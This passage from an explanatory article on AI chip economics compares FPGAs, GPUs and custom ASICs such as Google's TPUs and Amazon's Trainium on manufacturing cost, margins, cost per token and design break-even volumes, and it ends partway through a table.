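The toy layer from the earlier sections calculates its second output as 1 × the first input + 3 × the second input. On an FPGA, two chained multiplier blocks can do this. For the example (1, 2), the first block calculates 1 × 1 + 0 = 1 and the second calculates 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. Flip-flops hold the intermediate result, so the first block can start on the next example (3, 4) while the second finishes this one. Another pair of blocks calculates the first output, and a block memory supplies the weights.

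If the weights will not change, the designer can simplify the circuit further by building them into it. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits by one place, which on an FPGA only requires connecting the wires differently. Multiplying by 0 takes no circuit at all, and 3 times a number is the number plus its double. The whole layer then needs two adders and no multipliers. An ASIC designer could do the same, but the chip's weights could never be changed.

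Real layers have far too many weights for each to have its own circuit, so designers build as many multipliers as fit on the FPGA and feed them weights from memory, much as in a TPU.

### What reconfigurability costs

Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, took a set of circuit designs and implemented each one twice, on an Altera Stratix II FPGA and as an ASIC. Both used 90-nanometre manufacturing processes. The table gives the FPGA's average disadvantage:

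| Parts of the FPGA used | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35× | 3.4× | 14× |
| With multiplier blocks | 25× | 3.5× | 12× |
| With memory blocks | 33× | 3.5× | 14× |
| With both | 18× | 3.0× | 7.1× |

Dynamic power is the power a circuit uses for switching, as opposed to the power it leaks when idle. The delays are for the fastest FPGAs on sale. With the slowest, the first figure in the delay column rises from 3.4 to 4.6. Kuon and Rose thought the slowest FPGAs might be the fairer comparison because engineers design ASICs for worst-case conditions.

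The wiring is the main reason for the gap in area. In a similar FPGA that the two researchers modelled, the lookup tables and flip-flops took up only 3.4% of the logic area. The rest made them programmable, and an ASIC does not need it. That alone implies that the FPGA needs about 29 times the area of an ASIC.

Neural networks use a lot of multipliers and memory, so the bottom row is probably the most relevant. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every block on the chip would need only 4.7 times the area of an ASIC. They assumed that the large memory blocks are as compact as an ASIC's and that the other fixed blocks are twice as big. But fixed blocks hardly help with speed. If the FPGA is also three times slower, it needs roughly 14 times as much silicon as an ASIC for the same throughput.

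These measurements are almost twenty years old, but a newer comparison also shows FPGAs at a disadvantage. In *LUT-LLM*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) put the peak speed of AMD's V80 FPGA at 25 trillion 8-bit operations a second, at the clock rate their design reached. Nvidia's A100 GPU, also made on a 7-nanometre process, reaches 624 trillion. The A100 is programmable, but its Tensor Cores are fixed circuits, so comparing an FPGA with a GPU on matrix multiplication is now close to comparing it with an ASIC.

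### What the buyer gets in return

FPGAs are cheaper than ASICs for anyone who needs only a few hundred chips, because the buyer does not have to pay for designing a chip. Deloitte's *Hitting the accelerator* put the cost of designing an ASIC at tens of millions of dollars. Above some break-even volume, the ASIC becomes cheaper.

FPGAs can also be reconfigured quickly. *FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports loading a new configuration in about 0.3 seconds. Preparing a configuration takes much longer, although Microsoft compiles its FPGA designs daily (Rydberg, Emas and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperscale FPGA Engineering Systems at Microsoft*). The slowest part is writing the original design, which for a language model often takes one to two years and can exceed 100,000 lines of code. With a library of ready-made modules, Zhang and colleagues needed less than two months and about 1,000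 lines.

An FPGA's owner can also choose number formats that no GPU supports and arrange the memory so that the chip processes single requests quickly, and Microsoft did both.

### Catapult and Brainwave

Microsoft's first large FPGA project, Catapult, sped up the ranking of Bing search results. In a trial on 1,632 servers, reported in 2014, the FPGAs let each server rank 95% more documents with the same response times. From late 2015, Microsoft put an FPGA in every new server of its cloud service, Azure.

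Microsoft's Project Brainwave used these FPGAs to run neural networks. *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (Chung, Fowers and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers configured the FPGA as a processor with its own instructions, rather than wiring up a new circuit for each network. A single instruction could set off more than a million operations. The processor resembled a TPU but was built on less efficient silicon. Developers could run a new network on it without knowing anything about FPGAs.

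The main difference was that Brainwave handled requests one at a time. Many of Bing's networks were recurrent, like Google's LSTMs, and running such networks on one request at a time leaves most chips idle while weights load from external memory. Brainwave avoided this delay by spreading each network over enough FPGAs to keep all its weights in on-chip memory. An Intel Stratix 10 has 11,721 small memories that hold only 30 megabytes in total, but together they can deliver 35 trillion bytes a second, about ten times the rate at which an H100 reads its high-bandwidth memory.

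Processing one request at a time, a Stratix 10 FPGA reached 39.5 trillion operations a second on a large recurrent network, 82% of its peak. The first TPU reached 3% of its peak on one LSTM. The Stratix 10 computed with 8-bit floating-point numbers in Microsoft's own format, which had only two or three bits for the significant digits. Chung and colleagues estimated that such a format raised the chip's potential peak from 11.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit integers to 90 trillion. A slightly longer 9-bit version reduced the accuracy of three production networks by 1% to 3%, but further training restored it.

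In Bing, one network took 0.85 milliseconds on Brainwave, compared with 9 milliseconds on CPUs. Another took 5 milliseconds instead of 15. In both cases, the Brainwave version was more than ten times as large, because the engineers had cut down the CPU versions to keep response times acceptable.

The FPGAs' advantage over GPUs depended on the network. On one large recurrent network, with a single request at a time, the Stratix 10 took 2 milliseconds and Nvidia's Titan Xp took 179, although the GPU was working with 32-bit numbers and reached only 3% of its peak speed. The gap was much smaller in image recognition, because those networks use each weight many times per image. Microsoft tested an older Intel FPGA, the Arria 10, against Nvidia's P40 on the image-recognition network ResNet-50. With one image at a time, the FPGA processed 559 images a second and the GPU 461. With batches of 16,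 the GPU processed 2,270 a second, but with a 7-millisecond wait. *HPIPE* (2020) reports that an FPGA design that skips zero weights had four times the throughput of Nvidia's V100 on single images, but only 1.4 times when the GPU worked in batches of eight.

Software accounts for part of some published gaps between FPGAs and GPUs. *FPGA-accelerated machine learning inference as a service for particle physics computing* (2019) reports that ResNet-50 took about 10 milliseconds per image on Microsoft's Brainwave, against 100 on an Nvidia GTX 1080. Nvidia's P40 took about 2 milliseconds in Microsoft's tests, though the chip is not fifty times as fast as the GTX 1080.

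Microsoft offered Brainwave to Azure customers in 2018, for inference only. TOP500 noted that customers would probably train their networks on GPUs. Language models have since become too large to keep every weight on the chip. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, which would fill the memories of more than 100 Stratix 10s. Microsoft's newer inference chip, the Maia 200, is an ASIC with 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. According to The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces its latest AI inference accelerator, Maia 200, in Azure* (2026), the company says the chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest hardware it already had.

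### Language models on FPGAs

Researchers still report that FPGAs beat GPUs at running language models:

| Source | Model and FPGA | GPU and its precision | FPGA's speed | FPGA's tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B on a U280 | A100, 16-bit | 1.64× | 3.14× |
| Zhang and colleagues (projected) | Llama 3.2 1B on a V80 | A100, 16-bit | 6.55× | 4.13× |
| He and colleagues | Qwen 3 1.7B on a V80 | A100, 16-bit to 4-bit | 1.46× to 1.10× | 5.94× to 3.05× |

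Zhang and colleagues' design generated about 144 tokens a second on the U280, and they projected about 595 for the V80. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports 643 tokens a second at 0.044 joules per token for its own model on an FPGA. Nvidia's RTX 5090 generated 407 tokens a second at 0.403 joules per token.

Most of these comparisons are biased towards the FPGA. The RTX 5090 used 32-bit numbers while the FPGA used integers, and the GPU was measured at its fastest recorded setting, not its most energy-efficient. The U280 ran Llama mostly with 4-bit numbers, while the A100 used 16-bit ones, and the U280's version of the model was noticeably worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 12.7, up from 8.9. The A100 was also clearly faster when a long prompt led to a short answer, since a GPU can process all the words of a prompt in parallel.

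The most convincing test is by He and colleagues, because they also ran the A100 with 4-bit weights. Their FPGA design replaces many multiplications with lookups in precomputed tables, which suits a chip with many small memories and few multipliers. It was only 10% faster than the 4-bit A100 but about three times as energy-efficient. The speed advantage may depend on using a small model, which leaves much of a GPU's memory bandwidth unused. He and colleagues extrapolated that with a model of 32 billion weights, the FPGA would run at 0.8 times the speed of the 4-bit A100.

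GPUs with optimised software have also caught up with earlier FPGA results. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists FlightLLM, an FPGA design, as six times as energy-efficient as a GPU on Llama 2 7B. That GPU was the V100S, a generation older than the A100. He et al. found that an A100 with optimised software was 2 to 6.4 times as fast as FlightLLM and a similar design, and about as energy-efficient or better.

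All of this work concerns one user at a time, which is realistic for a robot or a home assistant. A data centre can combine requests from many users, which makes arithmetic speed the limit. A model with 1.7 billion weights needs about 3.4 billion operations per token. With ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, the V80 could never exceed about 7,400 tokens a second across all users, while the limit for an A100 is about 184,000. The A100's limit is about 25 times as high, and the card costs far less than 25 times as much. *SpeedLLM* (2025) gives rough prices of $17,000 for an A100 and $8,000 for a U280, an older FPGA card than the V80.

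### Deloitte's forecast for 2018

In late 2017, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that FPGAs and ASICs would make up more than 25% of the chips used to accelerate machine learning in data centres by the end of 2018. It expected sales of over 200,000 FPGAs, 100,000 ASICs and at least half a million GPUs. Those figures give FPGAs and ASICs a combined share of 37.5%. If their sales totalled 300,000, GPU sales could have reached 900,000 before that share fell to 25%.

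Deloitte reasoned that chip markets often move from general-purpose processors to FPGAs and then to ASICs, as Bitcoin mining did. Its figure for the number of FPGAs relied heavily on a statement that Microsoft was already using "hundreds of thousands" of them. But most of those were probably not used for machine learning. Computerworld reported in 2018 that Microsoft had been using the FPGAs in its Azure servers to speed up networking even before it previewed Brainwave. Microsoft's *Azure SmartNIC* describes FPGA-based network cards in all new Azure servers since late 2015, in a fleet of more than a million machines. Brainwave was running on tens of thousands of nodes in 2018.

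Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on what counts as a machine-learning chip. Microsoft's purchases alone may have been enough if every FPGA that could run a neural network counts, but 200,000 looks too high if the count includes only FPGAs used mainly for that purpose. The other numbers were also uncertain. Google had not disclosed how many TPUs it made, and Deloitte estimated 2016 GPU sales at 100,000 to 200,000 by dividing an estimated $500 million of revenue by a guess at the average price. The forecast was right that large buyers would turn to specialised chips, but the ones they went on to develop for AI, such as the TPU, Trainium and Maia, were ASICs.

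### Where FPGAs are used now

Networking is still a major use of FPGAs. Microsoft chose them for its network cards because it found ASICs too inflexible for network software that keeps changing, and ordinary processor cores too slow. Azure also offloads storage operations to an FPGA, according to Microsoft's documentation.

Chip designers use FPGAs to test a design before paying to manufacture it. For example, *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration* (2025) reports running Qwen3 language models on an FPGA prototype of a new accelerator. The main bottleneck was moving data between the accelerator and its host computer, which tests of the arithmetic alone would have missed.

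FPGAs also remain useful where an answer is needed almost immediately or where power is scarce. Particle physicists run small neural networks on them in under a microsecond to decide which collisions to record. Arora's group at Arizona State University is developing FPGA systems for glucose monitors and for reading out quantum computers. Defence systems and spacecraft also use FPGAs, partly because engineers can reconfigure the chips in places where they can't easily replace them.

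## Why do custom chips cost their owners less than GPUs?

Google and Amazon get several times as much peak computation per dollar from the chips they design themselves as other companies get from Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI compared the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, counting an H100 at its 2025 price as 1:

| Chip | Designer | Peak computation per dollar | Spending that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
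| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 | $0.6 billion |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.8 | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.3 | $32.0 billion |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 | $1.3 billion |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 | $1.6 billion |

Nvidia mostly sells its B200 and B300 GPUs as the GB200 and GB300, which combine every two GPUs with one Nvidia CPU. Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for 5% of the spending in Epoch AI's data for that quarter but, by these ratios, 11% of the new computing capacity.

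The ratios use Epoch AI's precision-adjusted unit, which multiplies peak speed by bit width. The TPU v6e provides 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, against the H100's 610 billion. The GB200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which gives owners roughly twice as many operations as at 8 bits if their models tolerate the lower precision. The adjusted unit does not reflect this advantage.

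Price is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at their selling price but the TPU and Trainium at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners. The TPU v6e is slightly slower than an H100 but provides almost six times as much computation per dollar, because Google pays about $4,100 for it while an H100 costs $26,000. The ratios are therefore a good guide to how much computation Google can afford, but they don't show whether a TPU is cheaper to make.

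### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI estimates that making one B200 costs about $6,400, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. The chip has two compute dies (pieces of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres each. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cuts them from a wafer that costs about $17,000. Roughly 65 dies fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI assumes in its central case that 60% of them work, so a working die costs about $440.

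The chip also has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory beside the dies, at about $15 per gigabyte. TSMC joins the dies and the memory in a step called advanced packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of the packages pass their tests. The dies and memory in a failed package can't be recovered, so their cost is added to the cost of the packages that pass.

With a packaging yield of 80%, the bill looks roughly like this. The last item is simply what remains of Epoch AI's total:

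| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two compute dies | $870 | 14% |
| 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory | $2,880 | 45% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $940 | 15% |
| Packaging, power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $1,710 | 27% |
| Total | $6,400 | |

For a given speed and amount of memory, specialisation can't make a chip much cheaper to manufacture. The dies, which do all the calculating, account for only about a sixth of the cost of making a B200, even including their share of the cost of failed packages. A specialised design that did the same work with half the silicon would save around $540 per chip, which is less than 9% of the B200's manufacturing cost and less than 2% of its price. Memory costs about the same per gigabyte for any kind of chip.

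The estimate covers the finished module only. It leaves out Nvidia's research and software, as well as the server, the network and the building.

### What Google and Amazon pay

Google designs the overall architecture of most TPUs and leaves the physical layout to the American chip company Broadcom, which also orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI added up the costs of each TPU's parts, as it had for the B200, then used what is known about Broadcom's profits to estimate the price Google pays. The prices of the Nvidia and Amazon chips come from executives' statements and analysts' estimates.

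| Chip | Cost to make | Price to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about $6,400 | $30,000–40,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | about $4,100 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | about $12,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | about $4,000 |

Gross margin is the share of the selling price that remains after the cost of making the product. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. Broadcom does not publish the figure, and the evidence is not entirely consistent. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's average, then around 75%. In 2025, Broadcom said they earned less than its other products, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. Tan later rejected a suggestion that the margin was 45% to 50%.

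Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The gap between 60% and 75% sounds modest, but its effect on the price is large:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{manufacturing cost}}{1-\text{gross margin}}$$

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $4,000 at a 75% margin. The same markup applies to every component. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with 61 gigabytes more memory, which adds about $1,000 to the cost of making it. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia would have to charge about $4,000 more for the H200 to keep its usual margin.

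Nvidia's margin on the B200 alone seems to be higher than its company average. A chip that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000 has a margin of 79% to 84%. Epoch AI cautions that Nvidia probably earns a lower margin than this, because it mostly sells GPUs inside larger systems with lower margins.

Gross margin also has to cover research, software and sales, but most of Nvidia's is profit. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the following quarter, in which operating expenses are about $11 billion, or 8% of the $130 billion in revenue.

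Suppliers take a smaller profit margin on Amazon's chips than on Google's. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, so it does more of the work itself, and its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. The Next Web reports that Google is now dividing its orders, with Broadcom designing the TPU 8t for training and the Taiwanese company MediaTek designing the TPU 8i for inference. A second supplier should give Google more bargaining power with Broadcom.

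### How much of the gap is margin?

The calculation below, which is not Epoch AI's own, uses Epoch AI's estimates to separate the effect of margins from the effect of cheaper manufacturing. It takes the GB200's price as $37,200, the geometric mean of Epoch AI's range of $33,000 to $42,000, and uses the middle of each range of manufacturing costs. The TPU v7's speed, 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. The other speeds follow from Epoch AI's ratios and prices.

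| | GB200 | TPU v6e | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion bit-operations a second | 40,000 | 14,700 | 36,900 |
| Price to the buyer | $37,200 | $4,100 | $12,000 |
| Computation per dollar of price (GB200 = 1) | 1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Manufacturing cost | $6,400 | $1,750 | $5,050 |
| Computation per dollar of manufacturing cost (GB200 = 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Price divided by manufacturing cost | 5.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

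The two TPUs give about three times as much peak computation per dollar as the GB200 at the price each buyer pays, but most of this advantage disappears at manufacturing cost. Nvidia's larger mark-up accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the TPU v7's 2.9-fold lead, and cheaper manufacturing accounts for the remaining factor of 1.2.

If Nvidia sold the B200 at Broadcom's estimated margin of 60%, the chip would cost $16,000 and score about 4 on Epoch AI's scale, close to Trainium2. Broadcom's margin is smaller than Nvidia's, but Google still pays Broadcom more than twice what its own chip costs to make.

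Trainium2 shows even more clearly that a chip can save its owner money without being cheap to make. It has about two-thirds of the H100's speed and costs Amazon $4,000, which gives Amazon 2.5 times as much peak computation per dollar as a GB200 would. But a B200 sold at its manufacturing cost would give more than twice as much per dollar as Trainium2 does at the price Amazon pays. Nvidia seems to have the more efficient product, and Amazon saves money by avoiding Nvidia's markup.

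These results are rough, partly because the $6,400 is the cost of a B200 module, while the table's speed and price are for a GB200, whose price also covers a share of a CPU and other parts. A GB200 is rated about 10% faster per GPU than a B200. Using the B200's speed instead raises the TPUs' advantage at manufacturing cost to 1.5 for the v6e and 1.3 for the v7.

The TPU v7 is also a fairer comparison with the B200 than the v6e is, because it has as much memory as the B200. Ibarra and colleagues put this at about six times the v6e's memory, which implies that the v6e has only about 32 gigabytes. Subtracting memory at $15 per gigabyte from the costs of the v6e and the B200 reduces the v6e's advantage at manufacturing cost from a factor of 1.3 to almost nothing.

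Prices are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v7 costs between $9,800 and $14,700, which puts its lead over the GB200 at a factor of 2.3 to 3.5. If Nvidia earned only its average margin on a B200, the chip would sell for about $25,600. The TPU v7's lead would then be 2.2, the product of 1.7 from margins and 1.3 from manufacturing. Margins would still matter more than manufacturing, but the difference would be much smaller.

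Finally, the calculation leaves out the one-off cost of designing the chip. Nvidia includes this cost in the price of its GPUs, whereas Google pays its own chip architects and compiler engineers separately. The TPU therefore looks somewhat cheaper than it is, by an amount that depends on how many chips Google makes.

### From the chip to the whole system

An owner also has to pay for servers, networks, buildings and electricity. In *TPUv7*, written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimated that the total cost of ownership of a TPU v7 is about 44% lower for Google than that of a GB200 would be. The TPU's peak speed and memory bandwidth are about 10% lower. It therefore provides 1.6 times as much peak computation per dollar of total cost, compared with 2.9 times when only the cost of the chips is counted.

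A TPU's cost advantage over a GPU shrinks when the comparison includes power, cooling and floor space, which both chips need. It would shrink further if Nvidia didn't also earn its margin on the rest of the system, including CPUs, switches and cables.

How much of the saving reaches anyone else depends on what Google charges. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes the cost of a chip to its designer from the cost to a customer who buys or rents it. SemiAnalysis has published several hourly figures, at dates between November 2025 and September 2026:

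| Chip and who pays | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| TPU v7, Google's own cost | $1.03 |
| TPU v7, bought by a large outside customer | about $1.21 |
| TPU v7, rented by Anthropic from Google | $1.60 |
| GB200, owned by its operator | $1.84 |
| GB300, owned by its operator | $2.36 |
| Rubin, owned by its operator | $3.57 |

The $1.21 is calculated from two SemiAnalysis results that differ only in whether they use the internal or the external cost, and is not itself a published figure. The last three rows come from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). Rubin is Nvidia's newest GPU.

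If the first and third rows are right, Google keeps a little over a third of the rent that the AI developer Anthropic pays. The arrangement still saves Anthropic money. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that, even with Google's margin included, a TPU v7 could cost an outside customer up to 30% less per hour than a GB200 and about 41% less than a GB300. However, $1.60 an hour is only 13% below the table's July 2026 cost for a GB200 and 32% below its cost for a GB300.

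Anthropic's deal with Google also allows a rough check on these numbers. The same analysts estimate that Anthropic is buying 400,000 TPUs in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis puts a finished GB200 rack of 72 GPUs at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. So Anthropic pays a bit more than half as much per chip for nearly the same peak speed. It is renting another 600,000 TPUs for an estimated $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip, enough for five years at $1.60 an hour.

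Customers without Anthropic's bargaining power may get little of the saving. Google's list price for the TPU v6e was $2.70 an hour in November 2025. Customers were paying about the same for an H100 in October 2026, although an H100 costs more than six times as much to buy. In a benchmark that used the list price, the TPU v6e performed about five times worse per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues object that no major customer pays close to that price, and that the software in the test was only a few months old.

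### From peak speed to useful work

All the ratios so far use peak speeds. Patel and colleagues argue that this favours Nvidia, because Nvidia and AMD calculate peak speeds from the highest clock frequency a chip can reach, even if it can't sustain it. In tests designed to be as easy as possible, Nvidia's H100 generation reached about 80% of its rated peak and the B200 generation between 70% and 80%. Google had less reason to exaggerate its chips' speeds when it was their main user.

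In real training runs, utilisation is much lower. Patel and colleagues assume 30% for GPUs as a rule of thumb. They calculate that, at the price Anthropic pays for TPUs, a TPU would break even with a GB300 at 19% utilisation. They think Anthropic can reach 40%, in which case it would pay 52% less for each operation it used. The 40% is a guess about a company with unusually good engineers, several of whom used to work at Google. The break-even point is more informative because it shows how badly the software could perform before the TPU lost its cost advantage.

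Measurements are now available for inference. Ibarra and colleagues' test, in which a TPU v7 was often slower than a B200 but cheaper to use, gives these costs per million tokens at the price an outside buyer would pay:

| Condition | TPU v7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user receives 100 tokens a second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Half of all answers are complete within 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

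The TPU's cost is 19% below the B200's in the first case and only 8% below it in the second. The difference was largest when the chips served many users at once and each user received 20 tokens a second. A dollar then bought 50% more tokens on the TPU than on the B200, and 77% more at Google's internal cost. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on the TPU, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. When the median answer took about 30 seconds, the B200 was slightly cheaper.

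The TPU gives about three times as much peak computation per dollar of chip price as a B200, but an outside buyer gets anywhere from slightly fewer to 50% more tokens per dollar from it. Those results are for 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's GPUs were cheaper than the TPU, but the answers were somewhat worse.

Nvidia's GB300 racks also did better with disaggregated serving, in which some chips process the prompts and others generate the answers. At mid-range response times, their performance per dollar was about 30% higher than that of TPUs that did not use the technique, even with the TPUs priced at Google's internal cost. Google uses disaggregated serving for its own models but had not finished adapting it for outside ones. Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close within months of their September 2026 test.

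### Does the threat of TPUs lower Nvidia's prices?

A customer may be able to save money on GPUs just by having an alternative. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware before installing any TPUs. In their view, Nvidia would rather invest in the leading AI developers than cut its prices, because lower prices would reduce its gross margin and alarm its shareholders. The investment pays for part of the GPUs, so it works like a discount.

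This is plausible, but the 30% depends on how one values the investment. Nvidia gets shares in return, and if they are worth what it paid, OpenAI has raised money but received no discount. Nvidia may also have invested for reasons unrelated to TPUs, such as expecting the shares to rise.

Nvidia's accounts don't settle the question. Its gross margin was 74.8% a year after Google began selling TPUs to other companies, which shows that it has not cut prices generally. Patel and colleagues would expect this if discounts take the form of investments, but it would also be expected if the threat had little effect. Nvidia has forecast a margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter. If its costs stayed the same, this would mean that prices fell by about 12%, but more expensive components would also reduce the margin.

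### Nvidia's case

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the idea that custom chips are cheaper in any sense that matters. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Says ‘Not One Company’ Can Match NVIDIA’s Performance Per Dollar* (2026) quotes him as calling Nvidia's technology "the best performance per TCO [total cost of ownership] in the world, bar none".

The remark comes from *Jensen Huang*, an interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for the TPU to Huang. Patel asked why anyone should pay for a flexible chip when AI consists of the same predictable matrix multiplications over and over. Huang answered that matrix multiplication is only part of the work, and that researchers keep inventing new kinds of model that need a programmable processor. He reckoned that better manufacturing improves chips by only about 25% a year, and that larger gains come from changing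 the algorithms together with the chip, the network and the software. He said this approach had made Nvidia's Blackwell generation up to 50 times as energy-efficient as the one before.

He also pointed to the several hundred million Nvidia GPUs already in use. Developers write software for them first, and a cloud company that buys them can count on finding customers. These advantages make a GPU more valuable than its speed and price alone would suggest. They matter less to Google or Anthropic, which have enough engineers to write their own software and enough work to keep their own chips in use.

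The best support for Huang's argument is that a system that costs more per hour can do the same work for less. Rubin costs nearly twice as much per GPU-hour as the GB200, but in early results from the cloud company CoreWeave, its output tokens cost about a third less at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about two-thirds less at 200 to 250. CoreWeave ran the test on a pre-production rack with an older language model, and Nvidia is one of its investors. The test compared Rubin with Nvidia's own previous generation, so it does not show that Rubin is cheaper than a TPU.

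*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a more extreme result from a comparison of Nvidia with AMD, its main rival in GPUs. The test replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on both companies' chips. On the model GLM 5.3, at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient. Even if AMD's chips had been free, each token would have cost more than on Nvidia's, because the owner would still have had to pay for power and hosting.

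That result is for widely used open-source software. With AMD's own software, the same AMD chips beat Nvidia's GB300 racks on cost over part of the range. A chip's cost advantage therefore depends a lot on who writes its software. Google's engineers have written TPU software for their own models for years, but their new software for running outside models on TPUs was still in private testing in September 2026.

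## When does designing a custom chip pay for itself?

A company that designs its own chip pays hundreds of millions of dollars before it has a working one. How many chips it must deploy to recover that money depends mainly on how much each one saves compared with buying GPUs.

### What the design costs

Engineers first choose the chip's architecture, which includes how many multipliers it has, how much memory, and how data move between them. They then describe the circuits in code, and design software turns the code into a physical layout. Much of the work is verification, which means running simulations to find mistakes before manufacturing. The company also pays to license the design software and ready-made blocks such as memory interfaces. Its programmers must write the software that will run on the chip.

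The factory prints the circuits through a set of stencils called masks, and every design needs its own set. SemiAnalysis estimates that a set costs over $1 million for the 28-nanometre (nm) generation of manufacturing, over $10 million at 7nm and up to about $40 million at 3nm, which Google's TPU v7 uses.

Engineers call handing the finished design to the factory "tape-out". If the first chips have a serious fault, the company must correct the design, buy at least some of the masks again and wait months for new chips. A chip that works may also get a second version. OpenAI's first chip, an inference ASIC called Jalapeño, reached tape-out in November 2025. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was already in production by August 2026.

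The best-known estimates of the total come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS):

| Manufacturing generation | IBS's estimates of design cost |
|---|---|
| 28nm | $85 million, later $51 million |
| 16nm/14nm | $310 million, later $106 million |
| 7nm | $222 million |
| 5nm | $436 million or $542 million |
| 3nm | $650 million |
| 2nm | $725 million |

The 7nm, 3nm and lower 5nm figures appear in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*. The higher 5nm figure comes from a 2018 IBS chart. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares this chart with one from 2014 and finds that the estimates for 28nm and 16nm/14nm had fallen by 40% and 66%. Either IBS had overestimated or design gets much cheaper as a generation matures. A similar reduction would bring the cost of designing a 5nm chip down to about $280 million.

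IBS also assumes that the company designs everything from scratch, which few do. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, points out that start-ups license whatever they can and that large companies reuse their own earlier work. Innovium, a start-up that made networking chips, built its first chip with $150 million. It had raised $402 million and still had $145 million in cash when Marvell bought it in 2021, so it had spent about $257 million of its investors' money on three generations of chips. AI chips can be relatively simple to design for their size, because they repeat the same multiply-add circuit many times. But Shilov notes that big companies can spend billions on a whole platform.

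$500 million is a reasonable round estimate of the cost of designing a modern AI chip, but the true cost could be less than half or more than twice that.

### The break-even volume

The number of chips needed to recover the design cost is:

$$N=\frac{\text{design cost}}{\text{saving per chip-equivalent}}$$

A custom chip rarely has the same speed as the GPU it replaces, so the calculation needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, defined as the peak 8-bit computing speed of one Nvidia H100. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

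At a saving of $20,000 per H100-equivalent, a $500 million project breaks even at 25,000. At a saving of $5,000, it needs 100,000.

How much Amazon saves with its Trainium2 chip depends on what it would otherwise buy. By the ratios in the previous section, Amazon pays about $6,000 for enough Trainium2 capacity to match the peak speed of one H100. An H100 costs $26,000, so the saving is $20,000. But in late 2025 a company could get the same peak speed from Nvidia's newer GB300 for about $11,000, which reduces the saving to $5,000. The smaller figure is the relevant one for that quarter, because the H100 was already three years old.

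The threshold is proportional to the design cost. At a saving of $5,000 per H100-equivalent, a chip that cost $150 million to design pays for itself at 30,000 H100-equivalents, and a platform that cost $2 billion does so at 400,000. The company also has to pay for a new design each generation, and sales of the old chip don't help to pay for it, except where engineers can reuse parts of the old design.

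### What a year's delay does

If the chip arrives a year late, it still costs $6,000 per H100-equivalent because its design is fixed, but the GPUs it competes with have improved. If they now give 30% more computation per dollar, the GPU alternative costs about $8,500 instead of $11,000. The saving falls by half, from $5,000 to $2,500, and the break-even volume doubles.

The last column below assumes that GPUs improve by 80% during the delay, which is the step from the H100 to the GB200 in Epoch AI's figures:

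| GPU price per H100-equivalent at the planned launch | Break-even on time | A year late, GPUs 30% better | A year late, GPUs 80% better |
|---|---|---|---|
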